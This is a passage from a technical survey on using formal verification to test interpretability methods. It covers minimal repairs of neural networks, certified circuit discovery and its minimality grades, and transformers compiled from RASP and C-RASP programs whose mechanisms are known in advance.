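The repair is minimal only for the chosen layer and measure of size. Suppose the method changes the output layer of the failing network. To correct the worst counterexample, it must increase the neuron's output weight and the output constant by a total of at least 0.1. If size means the sum of all changes, any split of 0.1 between the two is minimal. If size means the largest single change, the minimal repair raises each by 0.05. A minimal repair of the same failure can therefore change either number alone or both.

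Comparing layers doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the function is written. By the sum measure, the smallest repair to the output layer has size 0.1 and the smallest to the incoming layer has size 0.125, which suggests that the fault is in the output layer. The same function can also be written as b + 1.6 × ReLU(0.5a − 0.5b). The output layer then still needs a change of 0.1, but the incoming layer needs only 0.0625, so the smallest repair is now in the incoming layer.

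The experiments suggest that real failures can be just as hard to locate. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, using photographs that it mostly misclassified. With 100, 200 or 400 images to correct, they found a repair in each of the ten layers they tried. With 752 images, they found repairs in seven layers, timed out on one, and proved that no repair existed in the other two. Repairs to earlier layers often reduced accuracy on ordinary images more than repairs to later layers did. This is a good reason to repair a later layer, but only weak evidence that the fault is there.

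Proofs that no repair exists are more informative, because they rule out fixing the failure by changing that layer alone. They don't show that the layer works properly, since a network with errors in two layers may be impossible to repair by changing only one of them. They also depend on what the repair has to achieve. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network that violated a safety property, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair the network only by changing the last of its seven layers. But the property allowed either of two advisories, and they required whichever one the network already scored higher. Changing another layer might therefore still fix the original violation.

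Allowing a repair to span several layers can also change which weights it modifies. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) gives a toy classifier whose smallest one-layer repair changes a single output weight by 2.21. A two-layer repair with a total size of 2.11 leaves that weight unchanged and modifies others instead.

The question is cleaner if we count the weights a repair changes instead of measuring the size of the changes. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) covers the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a property hold. This is generally a harder kind of problem than verification because each candidate repair has to work on every allowed input. Even a complete answer may not locate a fault, since changing any one of four weights repairs the failing network above.

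A repair can even leave all the original weights unchanged. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) add a small patch network that acts almost entirely within the linear piece containing the failure. This identifies a region of inputs where the failure occurs, but not which part of the network is responsible. In the example here, that region is the half of the square where a > b, which is four times as large as the area where the property fails.

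### Has anyone run the test?

No published experiment appears to have scored interpretability methods on whether they find the part of a network responsible for a formally verified failure. The closest work uses these methods to choose which part to repair, then reports how well the repair worked.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts with a network that violates a fairness, security or safety property. It intervenes on each hidden neuron to estimate the neuron's average causal effect on the violation, then adjusts the weights of the 10% with the largest effects. For the safety properties, this brought the violation rate below 1%. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses an attribution method, Deep SHAP, to compare inputs that cause a violation with harmless ones and select the weights or filters "most responsible"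 for it.

A successful repair is weak evidence that a ranking of neurons found the cause, because repairs elsewhere in the network might also have worked. A comparison with repairs to the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be more convincing. In some cases, the method determines the location in advance, so the location isn't a finding. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, includes a method that repairs the final classification layer by design.

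Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is used to identify which layers of a language model are important for a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether these are also the layers where editing the fact works best, and reports "surprising differences" between the two. Finding where a model uses information and finding where to change it are different tasks, so anyone designing a test has to specify which one it scores.

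The best evidence on how to score such a test comes from fault localisation, a neighbouring field. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four tools on 22 faulty models. The faults were bad training choices, such as a wrong learning rate, not faulty weights, and nobody had formally verified the failures. At first the researchers accepted only the known fix for each model, and the best tool found an average of 31% of the listed faults. They then searched for other fixes by changing settings and retraining each candidate ten times, and found an average of 69 for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one. When they accepted these as well, the best tool's score rose to 61%.

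The original answer key was clearly too narrow. But part of the improvement is automatic, because the new score uses whichever accepted answer best matches the tool's output. A random guesser would also score higher under that rule.

### A protocol for a fair test

A proven property becomes a fair test of which part is responsible only when it comes with a proven claim about an intervention or with a known construction. The α family is simple enough to show what a test needs:

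1. State the property, its allowed inputs and its tolerance, and prove it or give a counterexample. Here the output must be within 0.1 of the maximum on the unit square. A search that finds no counterexample isn't enough, for the reasons in the last section.

2. List the components that a method may name. Neurons are a better choice than individual weights here, because rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't change the effect of removing it. The list should also say whether groups count. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, describe a small transformer in which switching off the attention heads alone or the MLP alone leaves a skill intact, although removing a circuit that spans both provably eliminates it. A test that removed one component at a time could wrongly mark every part of such a circuit as irrelevant.

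3. Fix the intervention and prove its effect. For α between 0 and 1, setting h1 to zero causes a worst error of α, so the network needs h1 exactly when α > 0.1. It needs h2 exactly when α < 0.9. Replacing h1 with its average of 1/6 gives a different answer, because the worst error is then 5α/6 and the network needs h1 only when α > 0.12. At α = 0.11, h1 is therefore necessary under one ablation and unnecessary under the other.

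4. Choose the scoring rule before running any method. It should accept every answer that meets the stated criterion, penalise methods that name everything, and report the score from guessing. In the failing network, a random choice among the six numbers finds a valid repair two-thirds of the time, so a method that succeeds in 70% of similar cases has shown very little.

5. Include negative controls. The networks at α = 0 and α = 1 behave identically but have opposite answers, so a method that names the same neuron for both must be wrong about one. A rescaled copy of a network should produce the same answer as the original. And at α = 0, h1 is a useful decoy because it is active and carries relevant information but has no effect on the output.

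This protocol is less demanding for methods that work by ablation. If a component counts as important when zeroing it breaks the property, then a method that zeroes each component and checks every input will get a perfect score by definition. For such methods, the test measures only the errors that come from sampling inputs, estimating effects with gradients or searching too few combinations. These errors are worth measuring, but testing whether a method has found the algorithm requires a network with a known algorithm.

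## Can the claim that a circuit is responsible be proved?

Only part of the claim can be proved. A verifier can prove that a circuit reproduces the full network's output on every input in a stated range, if the claim also specifies what happens to the components outside the circuit. The last section worked out such effects by hand for a two-neuron network, and verifiers can now do the same for networks with dozens of components. These proofs don't rule out other circuits that would do equally well. For a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, the proof became possible only after the researcher rebuilt part of the model.

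### Turning a circuit claim into a query

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a description of the bad output, and the claim "this circuit is responsible" includes neither. Hadad and colleagues make the claim precise in two ways. Let f_G(x) be the output of the full network on input x, and let f_C(x | α) be the output when the components in circuit C compute as usual and everything outside C is fixed at the values α. Let Z be the set of all inputs within a distance ε of some chosen examples, and let δ be a tolerance.

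Input robustness fixes the replacement values, usually at zero, and varies the input:

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Patching robustness fixes the input at an example x and varies the replacement values:

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the outside components produce on some input in Z

Patching robustness therefore covers an interchange intervention from every source input in Z, where an ordinary experiment would try a few.

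Suppose a circuit leaves out the neuron in the maximum network, out = b + ReLU(a − b). At a = 0.6, b = 0.5, the network outputs 0.6 and the circuit, with the neuron at zero, outputs 0.5. The error is 0.1, so the circuit passes a test with a tolerance of 0.15. If both inputs can vary by up to 0.1, the error, ReLU(a − b), reaches 0.3 at a = 0.7, b = 0.4, so the circuit is not input-robust at a tolerance of 0.15. For patching robustness, the input stays at (0.6, 0.5) while the neuron takes any value from 0 to 0.3. The output then ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, and the error is at most 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.25, the circuit is therefore patching-robust but not input-robust.

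Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network. To test input robustness, they feed both halves the same input and have the verifier search for an input on which the outputs differ by more than δ. To test patching robustness, they give the full network a variable input z and the circuit a fixed input x. Extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit's half. A version that combines three networks tests both properties together.

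### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always passes the input-robustness test, so a useful claim also has to say that the circuit has no spare parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of this, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. Pairs of equal nodes cancel, so the output is x₂. Setting a node to zero removes it from the XOR, and a circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of the remaining nodes is still x₂ on all four inputs.

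- A **quasi-minimal** circuit contains at least one node whose removal breaks it. {v₁, v₆} qualifies because of v₁, although v₆ does nothing.
- In a **locally minimal** circuit, removing any single node breaks it. {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough.
- A **subset-minimal** circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither node works alone.
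- A **cardinally minimal** circuit has the fewest nodes of any faithful circuit in the network. Here that is {v₁}.

(Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, …, v₅} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. In fact removing any one of its nodes breaks it, so it is locally minimal.)

Their main search algorithm is greedy. It starts with the whole network, goes through the components in a fixed order, and removes each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful. In the XOR network, whatever the order, it removes only v₆ and stops at {v₁, …, v₅}, although v₁ alone is also a faithful circuit.

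The greedy algorithm makes one query per component, so six here. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries for n components, or 21 for six. A binary search takes about log₂ n queries, at most three here, but guarantees only quasi-minimality. A single query can take a verifier 45 seconds, so these differences matter.

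A single greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network fails this condition, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is one that a single input could produce.

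I expect few real networks to meet the condition on mixtures exactly. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so a mixture in which they differ can't occur. If we allow such mixtures anyway, any of v₁ to v₅ left outside the circuit can flip the output, so the smallest faithful circuit becomes {v₁, …, v₅}, compared with a single node under zero ablation.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to check how far a circuit is from the smallest possible. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest set of components that includes a member of each is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower bound on that circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in a digit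 classifier with 34 neurons, which can take 6,579 queries per image. On some of the 50 images they tried, the greedy circuit matched the lower bound in size.

### What certification changed in practice

Hadad and colleagues tested four image networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The circuit components were individual neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the other three, where each filter scans the image for one pattern.

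For each network, the researchers built at least 100 circuits, using three test images for each circuit. In the classification tasks, all three images came from the same class. The sampled version of the greedy algorithm checked each removal on those three images, while the certified version used α,β-CROWN to check it on all images within ε of them. Both versions set the removed components to zero. For the classifiers, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within a tolerance of the full network's score. The researchers then ran the verifier on the sampled circuits to see how many were input-robust.

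| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction. The informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that fixing this took only 2% to 26% more components. The cost was time, since sampling took less than half a second per circuit. (The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.)

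The failure rate of sampling depends heavily on ε, the most each pixel can change. In the digit network, 46% of sampled circuits were robust at ε = 0.005, and none were at ε = 0.05. Over the same range, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons. The larger circuits don't explain much because they contain 85% of the network's neurons.

The output measure matters about as much. With ε at 0.01, certified digit circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when they only had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 15.8 when the correct class's score had to stay within 2, and 28.1 when every class's score had to stay within 4.

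For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero ablation and by replacing activations with their averages.

| Network | Zero ablation: size, robust | Mean ablation: size, robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 12 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 90 min |
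| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 3 min |

The CIFAR-10 result is the least useful. Its certified circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters under a tight tolerance of 0.1, and the verifier timed out on 31% of the robustness checks.

The certified digit circuits were probably smaller than the others because the certified method replaces activations with values from nearly identical images, which still carry most of the relevant information, whereas zeros carry none. In the digit network, certified circuits shrank from 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05 to 11.3 at ε = 0.005. If Z shrinks to the example itself, the replacements equal the original activations and even an empty circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues got an empty circuit once in their minimality experiment and excluded it. Patching robustness over a small region is therefore weak evidence about which components are responsible for the network's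 output.

All these circuits are also local. Each one holds for images very close to three examples, which doesn't establish how the network recognises a 7 in general.

### A stable circuit can still be wrong

A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't show that the discovery method would find the same circuit from different examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee this in *Certified Circuits*. Their procedure, which works with any discovery method, deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the component appears in clearly more than a fraction τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the circuit omits the component.

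Agreement across these runs limits how much a few changes to the dataset could matter. The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The vision experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives 1.17 and therefore r = 1. The language experiments reached r = 59 with p = 0.99. But those datasets had 100 prompts, so on average only one prompt survived in each run. The large radius comes from a discovery method that sees almost no data at a time.

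Anani and colleagues prove that a majority of runs will still include each component of the certified circuit after any r edits, with 99.9% confidence because the votes come from random samples. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged, because the threshold for including a component is 95% of runs. Suppose a component appears in 96% of runs at p = 0.6, and someone adds one example that always makes the method drop this component. Each run includes the new example with probability 0.4, so the component now appears in 0.96 × 0.6 = 57.6% of runs. That is still a majority, but it is below the threshold, so the component drops out of the certified circuit after a single edit.

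Even a complete guarantee of stability would not establish correctness, because a method that returned the same ten neurons for every dataset would be perfectly stable.

Anani and colleagues also measured the circuits' accuracy, but did not prove anything about it. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they built one circuit for each of 100 classes and set the channels outside it to zero. At their best sizes, certified circuits were 95% accurate using 34% of the channels, and ordinary circuits were 83% accurate using 70% of the channels. The full network was 78% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full network was 7% accurate.

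The researchers see this as a sign that their circuits capture the concept better. But it counts against faithfulness, because a circuit that is right where the network is wrong doesn't reproduce what the network does. The test is also lenient because it gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that named that class for every image would score 100%.

The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing. On three tasks, the full model, the ordinary circuits and the certified circuits all scored 100% on new prompts of the same kind, and the certified circuits used 38% to 75% fewer edges. This suggests that the procedure removes edges that aren't needed for the task.

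### A transformer rebuilt so that a proof is possible

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verifies circuits in language models, over a fixed list of prompts and a few candidate answers. A claim about closing quotation marks, for instance, concerns only whether the single or the double quote gets the higher score. Somani checks four properties:

- **Functional equivalence:** the circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program on every listed prompt.
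- **Edge necessity:** for every edge in the circuit, setting that edge to zero changes the answer on at least one listed prompt.
- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in ways declared irrelevant get the same answer.
- **Robustness:** changing every number in the final residual stream by up to ε never changes the answer.

The smallest models have about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One task is to close a quotation with the mark that opened it, and the other is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. Somani verified all four properties for a three-edge quote circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit. Running the circuits on every input would have been enough to check every property except robustness, which covers infinitely many perturbations. When Somani retrained the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" on robustness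 for both tasks, because of the layer that rescales activations. Removing that layer solved the problem.

#### Programs that training routed around

Learned attention is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Somani therefore replaced attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to choose where to read, then trained the models further to recover their accuracy.

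The accuracy recovered, but training had routed the computation around the programs, so the models could do the task without them. Somani then penalised models that still worked when a replaced head was missing. Each replaced head now mattered, but part of the mechanism had moved to another head later in the network. Somani finally succeeded by suppressing the heads both separately and together during training, and by replacing the new head with a program as well. The resulting quote and bracket circuits passed all four checks.

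Installing a known program in a model is not enough to establish ground truth about how the model works. The model can contain the program and answer every test question correctly while using a different mechanism to produce its answers.

#### Looking for circuits at the scale of GPT-2

For a larger test, Somani trained a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, but with attention and activation functions that are easier to verify. Somani then removed the model's rescaling layers through further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. Even before this change, the model differed from the GPT-2 that other interpretability researchers study.

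Somani searched this model for circuits in three rounds, each time using one set of prompts to choose the circuits and new prompts to test them. The bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, then 255 of 256, then 512 of 512. The perfect score came only after the circuit had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quote circuit made no errors in the first two rounds, but in the third, a circuit with 17 edges got one of 512 prompts wrong.

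Both tasks need the same steps, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in circuit size can't be due to the complexity of the algorithm. Somani attributes it to how the model distributes the two behaviours. An exact circuit that includes every attention head is of almost no use for testing a localisation method.

#### Building the circuit instead

Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one for the quote task by replacing two heads with programs and retraining the whole model. The model again learned to answer correctly without the programs. It could do this because the original model already had another way to get the answer. With both original heads set to zero, that model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly.

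The solution was to freeze every other weight and train only the weights through which the programs read and write. Removing the programs then also removes everything that training changed, so training cannot create a new way around them. The model now answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. One of the programs turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges:

embedding → first MLP → program head → output

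All four properties held on the 1,280 prompts, and verifying them took 67 seconds in exact arithmetic. Robustness was simple to check because the answer scores are now linear in the final residual stream. If u is the difference between the output weights of the two quote marks, changing each number in the stream by up to ε can reduce the higher score's lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in u. Dividing the lead by that sum gives the exact limit below which such changes cannot flip the answer. The smallest limit over all prompts was 0.01515, above the required 0.01.

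Setting any one of the three edges to zero made the circuit wrong on exactly 640 prompts, which are all the prompts in one of the two equally common classes. We should expect this because the edges form a chain, so cutting any edge stops information about the opening quote from reaching the output. The circuit then gives the same answer every time.

The proof applies to this rebuilt model. Somani does not claim that the original head followed the program, or that the original model had a three-edge circuit. The proof covers only the listed prompts, and a solver found an input outside the list on which a property fails. Somani did not verify a bracket circuit at this scale.

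The backup route also remains in the rebuilt model, which still gets 1,256 prompts right when both programs are set to zero. Every edge is provably necessary within the circuit, but the full model can do 98% of the task without the circuit's central head.

Somani offers a weaker alternative that doesn't alter the model. A small ReLU network learns to imitate the circuit, and a solver compares a proposed program with the imitation. One program for the quote task agreed with every example used to fit it, but the solver found a three-token input, a double quote between two exclamation marks, on which the program and the imitation disagreed. The original circuit also disagreed with the program on this input, so the counterexample refutes the program as an explanation of both the circuit and its imitation.

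### Could a verified circuit be an answer key?

A verified circuit can settle a claim of sufficiency or necessity if the claim specifies the inputs and the ablation rule. But it is a poor choice as the only correct answer. In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes are faithful under zero ablation, and five of these are subset-minimal. Two of them, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}, share no nodes. A benchmark that used {v₁} as the answer key would give {v₂, v₄} no credit, even though {v₂, v₄} provably computes the right output on every input.

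Language models have the same problem, though the evidence is measured rather than proved. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible. On the indirect object task, they found two circuits with 100% accuracy. One had 1,158 edges and the other had 1,289, and they shared only 96.

The ablation rule can change the answer just as much. At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues' ACDC circuits averaged 353 edges under interchange interventions and 2,195 under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, not only the selected ones, could raise the circuit's measured accuracy by 85 percentage points.

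Necessity is not stable either, because whether an edge is necessary depends on which other edges are present. Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge chain in GPT-2 that is 87% accurate on its own. Removing any one of its edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

A fairer benchmark would follow the protocol in the last section, specify which grade of minimality it requires, and accept any circuit that the verifier certifies. For example, under zero ablation, a method that returned {v₂, v₄} would pass if the benchmark required subset-minimality and fail if it required the smallest circuit. Such a benchmark is practical for small networks, because checking whether a proposed circuit is faithful takes one query, while finding a certified one took Hadad and colleagues up to 90 minutes on average.

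## How are networks built whose mechanism is known in advance?

Researchers build a network with a known mechanism by writing the algorithm as a short program, then either calculating the weights from it or training a network to follow its steps. Calculating the weights makes the mechanism more certain. Training produces more natural weights, but the network may learn a different mechanism, as happened when Somani installed programs in a language model.

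### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which can express only steps a transformer could carry out. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

A RASP program works on sequences with one value per input token. It starts from the tokens themselves and their indices, which are positions counted from 0, and builds new sequences with three main operations:

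- An elementwise operation changes each position separately, which is what an MLP does. On "hello", indices + 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
- Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The result corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages a sequence over the marked positions, as an attention head does with the information it copies.

Another operation, selector_width, counts the marked positions. If each position in "hello" selects the positions with the same letter, the widths are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

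The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

### From program to weights

Weiss and her co-authors used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) goes further by introducing a compiler that produces a transformer's weights.

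Tracr first turns the program into a graph of how its variables depend on each other. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. It converts each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and places these in layers so that each runs after its inputs have been computed. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr converts the result into weight matrices.

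For the fraction program, the result is a transformer with two layers and a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions describe the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On the input x, a, c, x, preceded by a marker for the start of the sequence, they take these values:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions the head averages over | frac_prevs |
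|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Every layer begins with attention, but is_x has to be computed first and needs an MLP, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP looks up each token and writes the is_x column. In the second attention layer, a head averages that column over the positions so far and writes the result to frac_prevs. At the last position, it averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get 1/2. The second MLP does nothing, and the output layer reads frac_prevs. The correct circuit is therefore one MLP and one head, and we know what each contributes on any input.

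The averages are slightly off because softmax attention can't give a position a weight of zero. Tracr scores each selected position 100 and each unselected one 0. The start marker scores 50, so attention falls back to it when the program selects nothing. At the last position in the example, the marker gets about 5 × 10^−23 of the attention, and the output falls short of 1/2 by about 2 × 10^−23. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this error away, so the output here is more accurate than it would be in exact arithmetic.

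A later MLP can also correct small errors. To compute selector_width, an attention head produces 1/(1 + w), where w is the width, and an MLP recovers w by sorting this value into buckets around the possible values. With at most ten tokens, the two closest values are 1/10 and 1/11, so an error would have to be much larger than these small errors to put a value in the wrong bucket.

### A library of compiled programs

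RASP programs are hard to write, and for some time few people used Tracr. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72. In a separate test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 in RASP with up to five attempts at each, and 96% of the 101 in Python.

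Every program had to pass five checks. Two used 1,000 sample inputs to compare the RASP program with a Python version and then the compiled transformer with the RASP program. Another removed programs that Tracr does not convert into equivalent weights. Tracr can therefore compile a program incorrectly, and 1,000 samples could miss a rare error.

The smallest networks can be checked on every possible input instead of a sample. If inputs to the fraction program have at most four tokens, each of them a, b, c or x, there are only 340. Someone could run the compiled network on all of them and compare its output and two internal variables with the program's. This would prove that the network behaves correctly and computes the right intermediate values, at least on the machine that ran the check, even if the compiler has bugs. With up to ten tokens and a vocabulary of five, there are about 12 million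 inputs, which is still manageable for a small network.

### Proving the program and the compiler

Exhaustive checks don't work for inputs of unlimited length. The alternative is to prove properties of both the program and the compiler. Suppose a program provably accepts only strings of balanced brackets, and a compiler provably gives each variable its own place in the residual stream that holds the right value on every input. Then the compiled network provably accepts only balanced strings, and we know which intermediate values it computes.

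The proof has to specify both the intermediate values and the dimensions each component reads, because a network can hold a value without using it, as in the α family of maximum networks.

Researchers have made progress on both proofs for C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, which Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced. This C-RASP program, slightly reworded, recognises balanced brackets:

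```
opens      = number of [ so far
closes     = number of ] so far
violation  = opens < closes
violations = number of positions so far with a violation
balanced   = (violations = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The string []][ has two brackets of each type, but its first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The program correctly rejects the string because this is a violation.

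#### The program

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, where each count becomes a running total that goes up by one whenever its condition holds. An existing tool, Kind2, then tries to prove a property for strings of every length. For example, it can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or return a string on which they differ.

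No algorithm can answer every such question about C-RASP programs, so some checks may never finish, but in practice many finish quickly. Jiang and colleagues used the verifier to search for small programs equivalent to a given one, and fed each counterexample back into the search. Within a 300-second limit, they found a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 languages, and the checks for each took between 10 and 91 seconds in total.

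They also learned programs from examples alone. For a language called D₂, the learned program was right on all 200 held-out strings but wrong on 2 of the 800 training strings. A proof is useful because a perfect test score can miss errors like these.

#### The compiler

Yang and Chiang prove on paper that every C-RASP program has an equivalent transformer with ordinary softmax attention that works on inputs of any length. The proof rewrites the program as a logical formula, then gives each true-or-false step of the formula its own pair of dimensions, which hold the correct value at every position. Because the construction specifies where these values are stored and what each component reads, it is much closer to an answer key than a guarantee about outputs would be.

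Attention computes averages, so the network can't store a count directly. It stores a count C at position i as C/(i + 1), where positions are numbered from 1 and the extra 1 comes from the start marker. Comparisons still work because both sides are divided by the same number. The number of layers is at most the depth to which counts are nested. The bracket program needs two layers because it counts violations that depend on other counts.

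#### What remains unproved

Nobody appears to have verified a program and then compiled it into weights that are proven to implement it. Jiang and colleagues verify programs without compiling them into weights, while Yang and Chiang prove that suitable weights exist. Tracr produces weights, but it compiles a different version of RASP, approximates some operations and has no correctness proof. Hand-derived constructions can also contain errors. For example, a reader found a mistake in how an earlier draft of the Tracr paper combined two selectors with "and".

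Another gap is that Yang and Chiang's construction uses real numbers, while a network that runs on a computer has finite precision. In the construction, two counts that differ by one are 1/(i + 1) apart. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1/2 are 1/2048 apart, so beyond about 2,000 tokens the network could store two different counts as the same number. In 32-bit arithmetic the same problem arises by about 17 million tokens, and errors in the averages could cause it sooner. A theorem about such a network would therefore need a limit on input length. Yang and Chiang do prove a result about fixed-precision transformers, but it covers translating transformers into formulas, not the reverse.

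*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that a restricted form of a related language is equivalent to C-RASP when outputs are rounded to a fixed number of bits.

Even with correct weights, the software that runs them could be wrong. *TorchLean*, which uses the proof assistant Lean, doesn't verify the fast low-level routines. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It uses a small, predictable compiler to translate a limited range of GPU code into Lean, and its proofs are about 32-bit numbers instead of real numbers.

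The numerical gap probably matters least for testing interpretability methods, because the inputs are short and the margins are large. A compiler error would do more damage, since it could put the wrong component in the ground truth.

### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

In a Tracr network, most weights and activations are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions, even in layers that don't use them. Tracr also aligns its variables with individual dimensions, so a person could often work out the algorithm just by looking at the residual stream. By contrast, trained networks seem to store many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

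An interpretability method could therefore do well on compiled networks by exploiting this simplicity. Thurnherr and Scheurer still consider these networks a valid test, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on them as a minimum requirement.

They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that maps between the original stream and the smaller one. Training penalised differences from the original network in the output and after every layer. For the fraction program, six dimensions worked about as well as the original 14.

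For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate but worked differently from the compiled network. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, stayed at around 0.8. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one appears to have stored the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the program therefore no longer described the network's mechanism exactly.

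### Training a network to keep the circuit

Comparing activations is one way to make a network follow a program. Weiss and her co-authors had earlier trained a small transformer to match a RASP program's attention patterns as well as its outputs, and reached 99.9% accuracy. But matching attention patterns only constrains which positions the heads attend to, and the network could still use the information they copy differently from the program.

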